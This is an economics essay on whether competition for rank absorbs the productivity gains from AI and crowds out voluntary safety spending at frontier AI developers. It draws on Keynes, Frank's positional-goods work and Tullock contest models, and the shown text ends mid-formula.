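# Will competition for relative advantage absorb AI's productivity gains and crowd out safety spending?

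## The question and the terms it needs

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high a century later, and he thought people would take much of the gain as free time. He thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough, and that people would work even that much mainly because most need some work to be content. This is the classic statement of the idea that productivity turns into leisure. Output per head has kept pace with the forecast, but working hours have fallen far less than Keynes expected. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts the American workweek at 47 hours in 1930, just under 39 in 1970 and 38.5 in 2012.

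Keynes saw a possible obstacle in relative needs, which people satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He distinguished these from absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. Relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", he wrote, because they rise with the general level. He expected absolute needs to matter more, and thought people would turn to other things once they had met them.

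Artificial intelligence raises the same question. It lets firms and states do more with less, and they can take the gains as free time, profit or greater caution, or use them to stay ahead of rivals. In most industries, this choice affects incomes and working hours. At a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind), it may also affect how long the company tests a model before release and how much it spends on preventing harms beyond what the law requires.

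### Rank, slack and safety margins

People care much more about rank for some goods than for others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the economist Robert Frank (2005) offers a choice between two worlds. In the first, you have a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the second, you have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house. But if the choice is between four weeks of holiday while others get six, and two weeks while others get one, most people choose the four weeks. Housing is therefore a *positional good*, something whose value depends strongly on how it compares with what others have, while holiday time is much less positional.

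Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, used it slightly differently. According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025), he meant scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow, such as Old Masters, unspoilt landscapes and leadership jobs. Frank's definition is the usual one in economics, and it suits companies well enough, since a good product sells badly next to a better one. Hirsch's version is still useful because it doesn't depend on envy. If ten people want three good jobs, they will compete on qualifications even if none of them cares about status, and if all ten study for an extra year, there are still only three jobs.

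A *positional externality* is the loss that one party's spending on rank imposes on others by lowering their relative standing. The standard example, from *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank 2008), is the job interview. When some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the rest look shabbier by comparison, so they have a reason to buy better suits too. Once they all have, everyone has the same chance of getting the job as before but has paid for a suit. This competition can also force people to spend more even if they have no interest in it. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) gives the example of parents who don't care how big their house is but must buy a bigger one when others do, because sending their children to an average school requires buying an average-priced house.

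*Slack* is time, money or computing power that a party does not need in order to keep up with rivals, and can put into leisure, profit or caution. (Organisation theory has a related notion, which Cyert and March, quoted by Suzuki, defined in 1963 as the gap between an organisation's resources and the payments it needs to hold its coalition together.) In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. As long as clients pay the same and other programmers have not caught up, the remaining eight hours are slack. The programmer might spend them checking the code for bugs or at the beach, so slack makes caution possible without guaranteeing it.

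*Absorption* means using a productivity gain to compete for relative advantage, leaving no slack. Harford also gives an example of this, in which a firm is about to sack nine of its ten in-house programmers and keep the most productive. Each programmer will put the eight spare hours back into coding, and nine will still lose their jobs.

Time savings also disappear for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Email made messages easier to send and PowerPoint made slides easier to make. According to Harford, this led to many low-value messages and to highly paid professionals making bad slides. Much of this clutter would remain even if competitors agreed to stop competing. In other cases, rivalry starts only after someone removes a restriction. *Another look at slack* argues that lifting a constraint can leave people with less slack, because it first allows them to compete in a new way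 and then forces them to. For example, once shops are allowed to open on Sundays, a shopkeeper who would rather stay closed may lose customers to a neighbor who opens.

A *safety margin* is spending, delay or testing that lowers risk beyond what law or immediate commercial need requires. A driver who replaces tyres while the tread is still legal is paying for a safety margin. The margin can shrink without anyone breaking a rule. An OECD document on nuclear safety warns that running a plant at higher power, extending its life or making several design changes at once can reduce the original safety margins "while fulfilling all the regulatory requirements".

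The commercial half of the definition is harder to apply. AI models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which does harm and also puts customers off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a firm that solved this problem would gain a large competitive advantage, so for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should itself produce a good deal of safety spending. Such spending is useful, but it is product quality rather than margin. The article finds neglect in forward-looking research on rare catastrophes, which is margin in the strict sense because customers don't demand it. A lot of real spending will fall between the two, and a company that counts it all as safety spending will overstate its margin.

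### Where a productivity gain can go

Suppose a company learns to do last year's work at 60% of last year's cost. The other 40% can go to:

- buyers, as lower prices
- staff, as higher pay
- owners, as profit
- leisure, if staff work fewer hours for the same money
- safety
- more effort to beat rivals

Only the last of these is absorption. A gain will usually split several ways, so the useful question is how much of it goes to rivalry.

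Lower prices are easy to mistake for absorption, because from inside a company the two look alike. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that replace workers with AI, shows why. In its competitive version a firm's revenue is

$$R_i = D \cdot \frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

where $D$ is everything customers spend and $Y_i$ is the firm's own output. A firm that doubles its output while the others stand still takes a bigger share of $D$. If they all double, every share is what it was before and, holding $D$ fixed, so is every firm's revenue. The paper's name for this is a Red Queen effect: each firm expects to gain ground on the others, and the gains cancel. But customers now get twice as many goods for the same money. The gain exists, and the buyers have it. A company in this position has no more slack than one that spent its whole saving on advertising, and its safety team may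 not much care about the difference. For judging whether society got anything out of the technology, the difference is large.

A gain can be absorbed without being wasted. If a company spends its productivity savings on training a better model to keep up with competitors, it has absorbed the gain because nothing is left for leisure, profit or caution. The spending isn't necessarily wasted, because customers may still value the model.

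National accounts show some of these destinations too. Friedman points out that American defence purchases rose from just under 1% of output in 1929 to somewhat under 5% in recent years, which may be an example of absorption. Over roughly the same period, the share of output that merely replaced worn-out or obsolete capital rose from just under 10% to just under 16%. This second change has nothing to do with rank, but it means there was less gain to share out than the growth in output suggests.

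### Three claims that can come apart

People who worry about AI competition tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The claims are that competition absorbs AI's productivity gains, that it reduces safety, and that voluntary safety measures cannot withstand it.

Evidence of absorption would be a task getting cheaper, followed by more effort or spending on rank, with little change in anyone's position and no extra slack. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models a case like this among research assistants competing for PhD places. AI makes all of them more productive, so more of them can show strong work. Because the number of places is fixed, each piece of strong work gives a smaller chance of admission, and the assistants can end up worse off despite producing more.

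That result comes from a model, so it shows only that this can happen. The older data that Wang cites from economics journals are more suggestive. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the top five journals nearly doubled while the number of published articles fell, acceptance rates dropped from about 15% to 6%, and papers nearly tripled in length. These data still call for some caution, because part of the extra length consists of robustness checks, and some of those presumably caught mistakes.

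Evidence against absorption would be falling prices, shorter hours, higher pay or profits that owners keep. The failure of an expected benefit to arrive does not by itself show absorption. For example, Friedman blames the absence of the leisure Keynes predicted mainly on widening inequality, arguing that the typical family's income grew much more slowly than output, so the typical family never had the gain to spend. Kashdan and Klein (2006) think the whole problem is smaller than Frank claims. They accept that positional scarcity is real but argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste, and they doubt that leisure is much less positional than the things Frank wants to tax.

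The claim about safety is separate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race in which one company cuts its testing to release sooner, the others feel they have to match it, and all of them invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same. Safety efforts that fall as competition gets closer, with the danger and the available money held constant, would support this claim. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Although an idealised game differs from a company with lawyers and a reputation, this is the pattern the claim predicts.

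An AI company may hurry for reasons other than competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into discounting (rewards are worth more the sooner they come), a hazard externality (a disaster also hurts people outside the company) and a contest part. A developer with no competitors would still want rewards sooner and have reason to neglect harm to outsiders, so only the contest part is evidence about rivalry.

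Cases where competition raises safety would count against the claim, and such cases are plausible. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated their investments, because safety is one of the things they compete on. But competition in the model also reduces profits, which leaves firms less able to invest in anything, so more competition does not always lead to more safety.

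The last claim is a prediction about whether voluntary measures will last. It would gain support if companies dropped or weakened their own commitments when a rival pulled ahead, particularly if they gave the rival as the reason. A commitment dropped for an unrelated reason, such as a new manager finding it tedious, would not count. Evidence against the claim would be a burdensome measure that no law required and that a company kept through a period of real pressure. A promise that nobody has yet had a reason to break is weak evidence either way.

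Theory does not settle this question. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed of development between zero and one, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed pace below the firms' maximum. Without any government, the firms can sustain an arrangement in which they pause when they are level with each other and not too far above the threshold. But an all-out race can also sustain itself in the model, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

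One of these claims could be true while another is false. Two airlines might spend all their savings on advertising against each other while the law fixes their maintenance schedules, so that competition absorbs the gains but safety doesn't change. A price war might leave two developers with no money for testing, in which case rivalry has reduced safety even though the gains went to customers. Rivalry might also cut a company's voluntary testing from six months to four and no further, which would reduce safety but would not be a collapse of the voluntary measure.

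### Safety level, share and adequacy

Safety spending can rise in absolute terms while falling as a share of a company's budget, so the company and its critics can make opposite claims about it and both be correct. Suppose a company's budget grows from 100 to 400 while its safety spending grows from 10 to 20. The *safety level*, the absolute amount spent on safety, has doubled, but the *safety share*, the fraction of the budget spent on safety, has halved from 10% to 5%.

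*Safety adequacy* is whether safety spending is enough for the danger at hand. It depends on how far the danger has grown, so neither the level nor the share of spending settles it. If the company's models now need 15 units of safety work where they used to need 8, its spending was enough before and still is, regardless of the share. If the need has gone from 10 to 60, its spending has gone from just enough to a third of what it needs, and even holding the share at 10% would have bought only 40. AI can also make safety work cheaper, so that 20 units of money buy more testing than they once did. A company's accounts can in principle show the level and share, but judging adequacy also requires an estimate of the danger, which is the number people disagree about most.

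## Why people and firms overspend on rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch argued that as countries get richer, people devote a growing share of their spending to competing for goods whose supply can hardly grow, such as houses with good views.

From the 1980s onwards, Robert Frank extended the argument to goods whose supply can grow, such as large houses. He claims that people overspend on these goods for the sake of rank, and so give up leisure, safety and other things whose value depends little on what other people have.

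### Frank's condition

According to Frank, caring about rank causes waste only if people care about it more for some goods than for others. Suppose someone could give up a week's holiday to pay for a bigger house. The house brings more room and a higher rank among the neighbours' houses, while the shorter holiday means losing a week of rest but very little standing. Rank therefore makes the trade more attractive, and some people make it who would otherwise have kept the holiday. Once the neighbours have done the same, every house is bigger and each ranks where it did before. The people who traded because of rank have the extra room, but they gave up a week that was worth more to them than the room alone.

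The gap between what one person gains and what everyone gains is easy to see in a simple formula for status, which Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, treats as a special case of a wider model:

$$S = \alpha\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $x$ is a person's own visible spending, $\mu$ is the average, and $\alpha$ is how much the person cares about the difference. Someone who spends an extra pound gains $\alpha$ in status. If everyone spends an extra pound, $\mu$ rises by a pound and nobody gains status.

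If people cared as much about how their holidays compare with other people's as about how their houses do, they would not overspend on houses, because the standing they gained from a better house would be lost through worse holidays. Frank gives the example of two rival nations, which would have no arms race if falling behind in domestic consumption hurt them as much as falling behind in weapons.

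### Two workers and one house near a good school

The same reasoning applies to safety. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Frank and Sunstein, 2001) describes two hypothetical workers, Smith and Jones, who each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. For each, earning more than the other is also worth $100, and earning less is as bad as losing $100.

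They leave open why the two workers care about relative income, but Frank (2024), in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?*, gives a reason that doesn't involve envy. A worker who takes a riskier job at higher pay can bid more for a house near a good school. Suppose there is one such house and the higher earner gets it. Getting it is worth $100 a week, missing it costs $100, and equal earners have an even chance, which averages out at zero. The weekly payoffs in dollars are then:

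| | Jones takes the safe job | Jones takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| **Smith takes the safe job** | Smith 400, Jones 400 | Smith 300, Jones 450 |
| **Smith takes the risky job** | Smith 450, Jones 300 | Smith 350, Jones 350 |

If Jones takes the safe job, Smith gets 450 from the risky job and 400 from the safe one. If Jones takes the risky job, Smith gets 350 from the risky job and 300 from the safe one. Smith does better with the risky job either way, and so does Jones. Both therefore take it and end up with 350 instead of the 400 they would have had from two safe jobs, and each still has an even chance of getting the house. Each has given up safety worth $100 for $50 more in pay. If they bid up the price of the house, some of that $50 goes to the seller.

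Write $w$ for the extra pay, $s$ for the value of safety and $r$ for the value of earning more than the other worker. The two get stuck whenever

$$w < s < w + r$$

which here is 50 < 100 < 150. The extra pay alone is not worth the danger, but the extra pay plus the chance of getting ahead is. Now suppose that they also compare their safety, so that being the safer of the two is worth $q$ and being the less safe costs $q$. The right-hand side shrinks to $w + r - q$. If $q$ equals $r$, no value of $s$ can satisfy the condition, which is Frank's point about equal concern again.

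An economist who watched Smith and Jones would conclude that they value safety at less than $50 a week. Governments make the same kind of inference when they estimate the value of saving a life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Frank and Sunstein try to correct these estimates using a Dutch finding that a family needs about 3.3% more income to make up for a 10% rise in everyone else's. On this basis, a worker who would pay $1,000 a year for a one-in-a-thousand cut in the risk of death if no one else paid would pay about $1,333 if everyone did. The correction is only half as large if half of the worker's comparison group are co-workers, who get the same safety and take the same pay cut. Frank and Sunstein suggest that the American government raise its value for a statistical life from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million.

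A published response, *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, argues that even the direction of the correction is uncertain, because it would reverse if people compared themselves with others more on safety than on income, or if they were glad when co-workers did well. Frank and Sunstein's estimates imply that people would be willing to spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop their co-workers getting the same raise, but the response cites direct evidence that only a minority behave like this. This objection weakens the school example less than the dollar figures, because Smith can want the house without wishing Jones any harm. However, the example gives no estimate of how large the correction should be.

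Frank also argues that the usual explanations of safety laws, employer greed and worker ignorance, fail. If a guard rail costs $30 a week and is worth $50 to the worker, an employer can fit it, cut the wage by $40 and leave both of them $10 better off, so even a greedy employer has no reason to withhold it. Ignorance can't explain the rules for coal mines, since miners had watched relatives die of black lung for generations. These arguments are weaker than the payoff table. The first holds only if wages adjust smoothly to every safety device, and Frank concedes that workers in some industries don't know the risks. Safety laws may also have several justifications.

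### Which goods are positional

Frank's argument about safety holds only if people care less about relative safety than about relative income. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical worlds. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of faculty, staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. About half chose the lower income. Holiday time was among the items for which the fewest people chose to be ahead of others.

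In a further survey by Solnick and Hemenway in 2005, quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Mea Culpa*, health and safety were among the least positional items, and good things such as restaurant meals were more positional than bad things such as potholes. A similar French survey gave mostly similar results. The finding that income is more positional than leisure and safety therefore looks fairly solid in rich countries. Findings from poorer countries are more mixed, and in some of these countries people seem to be happier when their neighbours do well.

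The economist David Friedman, a critic of Frank, argues in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* that good health care is valuable to him whether or not other people have worse. Frank agrees, and his explanation of why safety loses out to income depends on this point.

How much people care is less clear than the ranking. The Dutch estimate implies that about a third of the benefit of a raise disappears when everyone else gets one. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) reports estimates as high as 50–60% for income spent on consumption. There is less evidence from what people do than from what they say. One study that Frank and Sunstein describe found that a woman whose sister had no paid job was 16 to 25% more likely to work outside the home if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband. This is useful because decisions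 about work also determine whether people take a productivity gain as leisure.

Some kinds of safety are positional. In his 2004 lecture, Frank notes that a driver's odds of dying in a collision rise about fivefold if the other vehicle is one of the heaviest on the road, such as a 7,500-pound Ford Excursion. Someone who buys a heavier car for protection makes other drivers less safe and gives them a reason to buy heavier cars too. People can therefore spend too much on safety that depends on having more than others and too little on safety that protects them regardless of what others have. The table with Smith and Jones applies only to the second kind.

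### Does rank take a growing share?

If Hirsch was right, a growing share of each productivity gain should be spent on rank. Bosworth and Snower (2021) give a plausible reason in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*: people can get enough food but never enough status, because others keep raising the standard. The surveys offer little support. Solnick and Hemenway (2005) found that income had no significant effect on how positional people's answers were. But they compared richer and poorer people at one moment, while Hirsch's claim is about whole societies over decades.

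Frank's main evidence from trends over time is house size. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, though the median family's real income rose by less than 15%. He attributes this to an "expenditure cascade", in which the rich build bigger houses, which changes what people just below them think adequate, and so on down the income scale. Another explanation, from a critique by the libertarian Cato Institute, is that mortgage rates fell from an average of 12.7% in 1980 to 7% in 2001. On a thirty-year loan, that cuts the monthly payment per dollar borrowed by almost two-fifths, which would let buyers afford larger houses. Part of the 1980 rate only compensated lenders for inflation, so the real saving was smaller. Even so, the growth of houses is weak evidence for a cascade on its own.

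A comparison between places gives slightly better evidence. Frank and two colleagues studied 181 American school districts in 2000, measuring inequality as the ratio of family income at the 95th percentile to median family income. Districts with a ratio one point higher had median house prices about $38,000 higher on average, after adjusting for median income, the share of retired people and school spending. Danville, Indiana, had more than twice the ratio of Mount Vernon, Illinois, and its median house cost twice as much, although its median income was $10,000 lower. But Danville is within commuting distance of Indianapolis, which could also raise house prices, and the reported regression doesn't adjust for nearness to a large city.

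The theory of cascades is also unsettled. Hopkins points out that models like Frank's (1985), in which people care only about their rank, generally predict that more inequality will reduce status spending. In those models, a change at the top alone can't affect the middle. Cascades can occur only if people care how far they are behind those above them. Who gains from restraint also depends on how people feel about their relative position. If they enjoy being ahead, everyone can be better off when all spend less on display, but if they dislike inequality in either direction, the rich lose, as a polluter does when it has to pay for the damage it causes.

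Bosworth and Snower go further and describe how technical advance could make people worse off overall. In their model people get satisfaction from goods and from cooperation within a social group, such as friends or a workplace team. Technology raises the output of goods but doesn't make friendship any more productive. A fraction $\gamma$ of goods is non-positional and the rest serve status. People compare themselves only with outsiders, so a smaller group leaves more people to compete with. In the simplest case, where time with friends doesn't reduce output, groups settle at the size

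$$N = \frac{\alpha}{\beta\,\pi\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the productivity of relationships, $\beta$ the productivity of work and $\pi$ the pride people take in being ahead. When $\beta$ rises, getting ahead of outsiders pays better and groups shrink. Growth then helps people through non-positional goods and harms them through lost relationships and more status rivalry. The harm outweighs the benefit when $\gamma$ is below approximately

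$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\alpha N}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon+\pi}{2\pi}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of envy.

In a rough calibration for Britain, Bosworth and Snower set the first factor at 1.42, based on estimates of the monetary value of friends and neighbours, and use $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\pi = 1/1.75$. They conclude that growth lowers welfare if less than 64% of consumption is non-positional, and cite research estimating this share at 80% at most. But with their inputs the second factor is 1.375 and the product is about 1.95, which is impossible for a share. Multiplying by $\pi$ where the formula divides by it gives 0.64. The same inputs also imply groups larger than the whole population, and in that range the model has a single group and growth raises welfare. The model still shows how technical advance could do harm, but the calibration is no evidence that it does. The calibration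 also doesn't test Hirsch's prediction, because the basic version of the model fixes the share of status goods and an extension assumes that it rises.

People can also care about rank without distorting the economy. Aronsson and colleagues study people who divide their income between consumption and saving and care about both relative consumption and relative wealth. Someone who spends more today gains rank in consumption but loses rank in wealth. If the two concerns are equally strong, they cancel, and people save the right amount, as judged by a government that gives no weight to rank for its own sake. A government that counts people's feelings about rank must also consider how much they compare themselves with foreigners, because it deals only with the harm its own citizens do to one another.

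In 2009, Arrow and Dasgupta found a related result for people who care about relative consumption but not about wealth. If that concern is the same at every date, it doesn't distort saving, since spending early to get ahead means falling behind later. Both results resemble Frank's condition of equal concern. We can't infer from them that leisure or safety is also undistorted, because the people in Aronsson and colleagues' model choose only how much to consume and save.

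### Which rivalry is wasteful?

In another post, *Against Makeup?*, Hanson asks whether Frank would follow the survey evidence when it is inconvenient. Beauty and sport seem to be highly positional, education at least as positional as income, and government spending far more so. Anyone who applied this evidence consistently would therefore tax makeup and cut subsidies for sport and schools. In *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, David Friedman similarly argues that if a Harvard degree helps its holder mostly at the expense of people without one, society is spending far too much on education.

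This is a good objection to Frank's choice of what to tax. It weakens the argument about safety much less, because Hanson accepts that the same data tentatively support subsidizing air quality and safe devices, and taxing work relative to leisure.

One answer to Hanson is that status seeking has useful by-products. A reader commenting on his post argued that if everyone competes to be well educated, society becomes better educated even if nobody changes rank. The philosopher Christopher Freiman argues that goods like education aren't truly positional, because a larger supply can benefit those who have least of them without changing their rank. Hanson replies that survey respondents had presumably allowed for the by-products they knew about, so only unknown ones could change the conclusion. But people answering a questionnaire about their own preferences may well not have considered these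 wider effects.

The Cato Institute critique adds that people often copy others because they have learned something from them. Patients wanted open-heart surgery after seeing it work for other patients, and nobody could want a mobile phone before hearing about one. The economist Dwight Lee complains that Frank ignores creative destruction, the process by which new products and firms replace old ones. Both are right that people who buy something after a neighbour does may not be thinking about rank at all. Frank needs evidence that people would have bought less if they could have kept their rank, and spending totals can't provide it.

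### From households to firms

Frank argues that relative position matters mainly because it determines who gets things like school places and good jobs. The theory can therefore apply to companies as well as people. A company feels no envy, and surveys about houses and holidays are a poor guide to what its managers will do. But those managers have reason to care about rank when it determines which company wins a contract, hires the best engineers or attracts investors. Frank also has a reply to some critics who think the whole subject is about envy and that governments shouldn't cater to it. He says that laws against bank robbery don't endorse greed.

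In the condition for Smith and Jones, $r$ is then the value of a prize, which depends on how the market divides its rewards. If the second-best product earns nearly as much as the best, $r$ is small and two firms may both choose safety. Kashdan and Klein object that Frank's case relies on winner-take-all markets being widespread. For firms, one can check this industry by industry. The theory of contests covers how much a given effort raises the chance of winning.

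Firms may also compete on safety, which makes $q$ positive and weakens the pressure to cut safety, but only if customers can tell which firms are safer. Frank and Sunstein expect workers to compare themselves with others less on safety than on income, partly because safety is harder to observe. Buyers of an AI model have a similar difficulty. They can try the model, but they can't easily tell how thoroughly its developer tested it for rare disasters.

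The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. Smith and Jones bear it themselves, so both would welcome a rule that kept them in the safe job. A firm may put much of the risk on outsiders, which is the hazard externality again. If that leaves $s$ below $w$, the firm will take the risk even without a rival, and two such firms would not support a rule against it.

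## What cheaper effort does in a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of a contest in 1980, thinking of lobbyists who compete for government favours. Rivals buy effort, such as advertising, lawyers' hours or research, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. It works like a raffle in which someone with a quarter of the tickets has a one-in-four chance of the prize, and losing tickets aren't refunded. In this model, when effort gets cheaper for everyone, the rivals buy more of it and spend as much as before.

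### Why nothing is left over

Let $n$ rivals compete for a prize worth $V$, and let effort cost $c$ per unit. If rival $i$ buys $x_i$ units and all the rivals together buy $X$, rival $i$ can expect

$$\pi_i = \frac{x_i}{X}\,V - c\,x_i$$

It pays to buy more effort until the next unit adds only as much to the expected prize as it costs, which happens when

$$\frac{X - x_i}{X^2}\,V = c$$

Identical rivals all buy the same amount $x$, so $X = nx$. Solving for $x$ and then multiplying by $n$ and $c$ gives

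$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2 c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{total spending} = ncx = \frac{(n-1)V}{n}$$

The cost $c$ affects how much effort each rival buys, but not total spending. When everyone pays the same price, a rival's share of the effort is also its share of the spending. A price cut therefore lets each pound buy more effort, but doesn't change how many pounds are worth spending.

Two rivals compete for a prize of 100. When a unit of effort costs 1, each buys 25 units and together they spend 50. If the cost falls to 0.5, each buys 50 units and their total spending stays at 50. In both cases, each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 25 after costs.

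Both would have done better to keep the saving. If both had stayed at 25 units, each would have spent 12.5 and could expect 37.5. But if only one stays at 25, the other can buy about 46 units, win 65% of the time and expect about 42. The one that held back expects only 23, so it has reason to buy more too. Smith and Jones had the same problem with the risky job.

*Dissipation* is the rivals' total spending as a fraction of the prize. It is a half in this example, but absorption is complete because the rivals gain nothing from the fall in costs. Each of $n$ rivals expects a profit of $V/n^2$, which is 25 with two rivals and 1 with ten.

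This analysis describes rivals who have already settled on their best amounts of effort, whereas the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races follow each side's reactions over time. It also assumes the contest endangers no one, so the effect on safety requires separate analysis in models that add a possible catastrophe.

### When some of the saving survives

Cheaper effort does save money if only one rival gets it. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the solution for rivals with different costs. If one rival's cost per unit of effort falls from 1 to 0.5 while the other's stays at 1, the first buys 44.4 units and the second buys 22.2. Each spends 22.2, so total spending falls from 50 to 44.4. The lower-cost rival wins two-thirds of the time and has an expected gain of 44.4 after costs, compared with 11.1 for the other. Spending falls because the higher-cost rival buys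 less effort, which lets the lower-cost rival spend a little less too.

A bigger cost advantage reduces total spending further. If one rival pays a tenth of what the other pays for the same effort, the two together spend only 16.5, and the leader can expect to keep almost 83 after its own spending. A company that gets a powerful AI tool before anyone else may therefore have a good deal of slack, but under the formula total spending returns to 50 once its rival has the tool too. Companies may also try to create such a lead. *Contests with Investment* (Münster, 2006) studies rivals who can invest in lowering their own cost of effort before a contest that the highest effort always wins. When they invest at the same time and don't randomise, they end up with unequal costs, spend less on effort than they would if they couldn't invest, and don't use up the whole prize.

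If everyone's costs fall together, the outcome depends on the shape of costs and returns. For a fixed prize, Corchón's general condition amounts to

$$x\,C'(x) = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}\,\varepsilon(x)$$

where $C'(x)$ is the cost of one more unit and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the percentage by which 1% more effort raises a rival's weight in the contest. In the raffle, $\varepsilon$ is always 1 and the left-hand side is simply what each rival spends. The table shows some other cases, all with two identical rivals and a basic prize of 100.

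| Change to the basic contest | Total spending at cost 1 | Total spending at cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Each rival has only 15 to spend | 30 | 30 |
| Each rival can use at most 20 units | 40 | 20 |
| Costs rise with the square of effort ($cx^2$) | 25 | 25 |
| A rising cost stays as it was ($cx + 0.01x^2$) | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Returns level off (weight $x/(x+50)$) | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Each unit of effort adds 0.25 to the prize | 66.7 | 100 |

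A limited budget reduces what rivals spend on the contest, but it doesn't let them save when effort gets cheaper. If each has only 15 to spend, it spends all 15 at either price and gets twice as much effort at the lower one. A limit on effort does let rivals save when the price falls. If neither can use more than 20 units, because chips are scarce or the number of entries is capped, halving the price halves what they spend.

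Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, find a similar difference when rivals pay for repeated tries at a design and the best design wins. With unlimited tries, the rivals' total spending equals the prize on average, whatever a try costs, so halving the cost doubles the number of tries. But if two rivals get at most two tries each and can submit the better one, then by their formulas the pair spends about 3.8 for a prize of 100 when a try costs 1, and about 1.9 when a try costs 0.5.

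Convex costs, which rise faster than effort, also reduce dissipation. Frankel and Kartik (2026) note in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* that if costs grow as $x^\gamma$, spending in Tullock's contest is $1/\gamma$ of what it would be with linear costs. With $\gamma = 2$, our two rivals spend 25. But they still save nothing if AI cuts the cost by the same proportion at every level of effort. If AI halves the cost, for example, they buy about 41% more effort and spend 25 again. They save money only if AI leaves unchanged some cost that rises with effort, such as the cost of coordinating a larger project. In the table's example, they keep about a third of what they would have saved by holding their effort steady.

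They also keep about a third in the example where returns level off. Returns could level off if customers hardly notice further improvements, so that doubling the effort does little more to win them over.

Effort that enlarges the prize has the opposite effect. When the cost of effort halves, the prize in the example grows from 116.7 to 150, but spending grows by the same amount, so the rivals together still keep 50. The effect on everyone else depends on why the prize grew. Customers gain if the market is larger because the product is more useful, but taxpayers bear the cost if the rivals have lobbied for a larger subsidy.

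### What makes the contest more expensive

Total spending rises in proportion to the prize. It also rises with the number of rivals, from 50 with two rivals to 75 with four and 90 with ten. AI could affect both the prize and the number of rivals, for example by making a market more valuable or easier for new firms to enter.

Corchón also considers people who can choose between entering the contest and doing productive work. If productive work pays $\rho$, people enter until the contest pays no better. In the raffle version, a prize of $V$ then attracts $\sqrt{V/\rho}$ rivals. With a prize of 100, there are two rivals if productive work pays 25 and five if it pays 4. A technology that makes productive work pay better should therefore draw people out of contests, unless it raises the prizes by the same proportion.

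Tullock's model also has an exponent $r$ for how sensitive the contest is to effort. The chance of winning becomes $x_i^r / \sum_j x_j^r$, and as long as $r$ is not too large, total spending is

$$\frac{r\,(n-1)\,V}{n}$$

The raffle has an exponent of $r = 1$. With two rivals, raising $r$ to 1.5 raises spending from 50 to 75, and at $r = 2$ spending reaches 100, the full value of the prize. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), rivals use up the whole prize in every Tullock contest with an exponent of 2 or more. In *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, Che and Gale (1997) mention that the exponent can be read as a feature of the political culture. In a market, the exponent would be high when a slightly better product takes nearly all the customers. Economists have measured a case close to this extreme, in which stock traders race to be a few microseconds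 faster.

AI may change the exponent as well as the cost of effort. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of peer review, AI makes it easier for authors to polish their papers, but also for reviewers to shirk while appearing to do their job. How much authors gain from polishing depends on what the reviewers do. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a dramatic surge in research funding proposals associated with AI, which might bring the cost of effort close to zero, but leaves the analysis of such contests to future work.

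In some contests, cheaper effort raises total spending even when the prize is fixed. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example with many contestants, a fixed fraction of whom win. Effort adds to a score that also depends on luck, and costs rise with the square of effort. If the cost of any given effort halves, everyone works twice as hard and spends twice as much. This happens because an extra unit of effort is worth the same however hard everyone else works. In a raffle, by contrast, each ticket is less likely to win when others buy more, which holds spending down.

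Convex costs don't help when people use effort to signal how good they are. In the simplest case that Frankel and Kartik study, the fraction of the benefit that signalling uses up is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + \sigma}$$

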